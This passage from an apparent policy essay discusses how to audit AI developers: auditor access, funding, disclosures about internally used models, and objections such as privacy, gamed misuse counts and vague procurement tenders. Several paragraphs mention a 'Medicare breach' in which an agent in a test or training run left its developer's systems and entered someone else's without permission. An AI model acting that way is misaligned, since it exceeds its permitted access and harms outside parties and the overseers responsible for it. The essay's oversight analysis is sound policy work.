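To test what kind of access matters, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than seeing inside the model when the task was to measure unequal treatment of two groups, but seeing inside was decisive when the task was to catch a developer that had substituted the answer to a different question.

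The models in those two tests were small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to frontier models, but the distinction is sensible. Auditors who trust the logs need a large random sample to estimate how often something happens. If they suspect that somebody has edited the logs, they need deeper access or an independent copy for comparison. Chats from court records and FOI releases are independent copies, but there are few of them.

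Funding is a harder problem because, under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Stein and colleagues cite research on drug safety studies to warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. If every auditor had to check a public list of cases, a friendly auditor would find it harder to look only where the company was confident.

### Use inside the developer

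Developers also use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders normally learn about a system from customers, researchers and the press, and that a model used only inside the company produces no such signals. It also produces almost no public records, because a developer doesn't need to issue a tender to use its own model. The Medicare breach is an exception, because the agent left the company's systems and affected somebody else's.

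To fill the gap, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures that include the tasks internal models perform, how long they run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. They suggest updating information on the models' abilities after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This would be a considerable improvement on the quarterly risk summaries, which go to officials and don't have to follow a common format.

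However, it might not have revealed the Medicare breach. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by privileged tasks, such as AI research and maintaining the company's infrastructure. OpenAI's review covered test and training runs, and an agent researching medical spending in such a run may fall outside that definition. One more question would close this gap: can any agent in training or testing reach the open internet, and what stops it from entering systems without permission?

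### Objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping logs, especially when they contain details of people who never consented. But most of the proposals need only totals, which Stein and colleagues note usually contain no personal information. For the rest, a retention rule can be limited to official uses, and an auditor can examine chats without publishing them. Asking users to donate their chats would avoid the consent problem, but people may decline or behave differently if they know others will read their chats, so the sample would be biased.

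Developers also worry that figures on use by sector could show competitors where to find customers, and that details of misuse could teach attackers what works. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying the release of sensitive facts and giving the rest to regulators or auditors in confidence. This addresses most of the worry about competitors but is less satisfactory for the public, because a regulator that promises full confidentiality can become too close to the companies, a problem Stein and colleagues also raise. A reasonable compromise would be to keep prompts and security details confidential but publish the number of users, queries and incidents for each public contract.

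Another problem with publishing misuse counts is that a developer can improve its figures by looking less hard for misuse. This is another reason to have auditors test the monitoring against outside cases. A company that reported few misuses but missed most of the known ones would then look worse than one that reported many.

Cost is mainly a problem for small agencies and suppliers. A town with four chatbot subscriptions shouldn't have to write a monthly report. Contracts above a certain size could require the supplier to report usage totals automatically, while smaller ones could require only basic record retention. Large developers already count queries for billing, so this should add little expense for them.

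The hardest objection to answer is that buyers will write vaguer tenders once they know somebody is monitoring them. An agency that expects criticism for buying "facial recognition" can ask for "identity support tools", and a military can stop publishing tenders altogether. The records would then show a fall in AI purchases even if the true number rose.

Buyers can obscure only so much in a tender, because suppliers need to know what to build and vague tenders attract poor bids. A rule could also require the award notice, rather than the tender, to name the product and its underlying model, since the buyer knows by then what it has chosen. Researchers can look for evasion by tracking known suppliers as well as keywords. If payments to a face-recognition company keep rising while the term "face recognition" disappears from tenders, buyers are probably still purchasing the technology under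 another name.

These remedies work only on governments that accept rules about publication. They don't work on a foreign military, and each report on its tenders gives it another reason to hide later ones. Researchers who study such buyers may do better to save every document but publish only totals, even though this makes their work harder to check.
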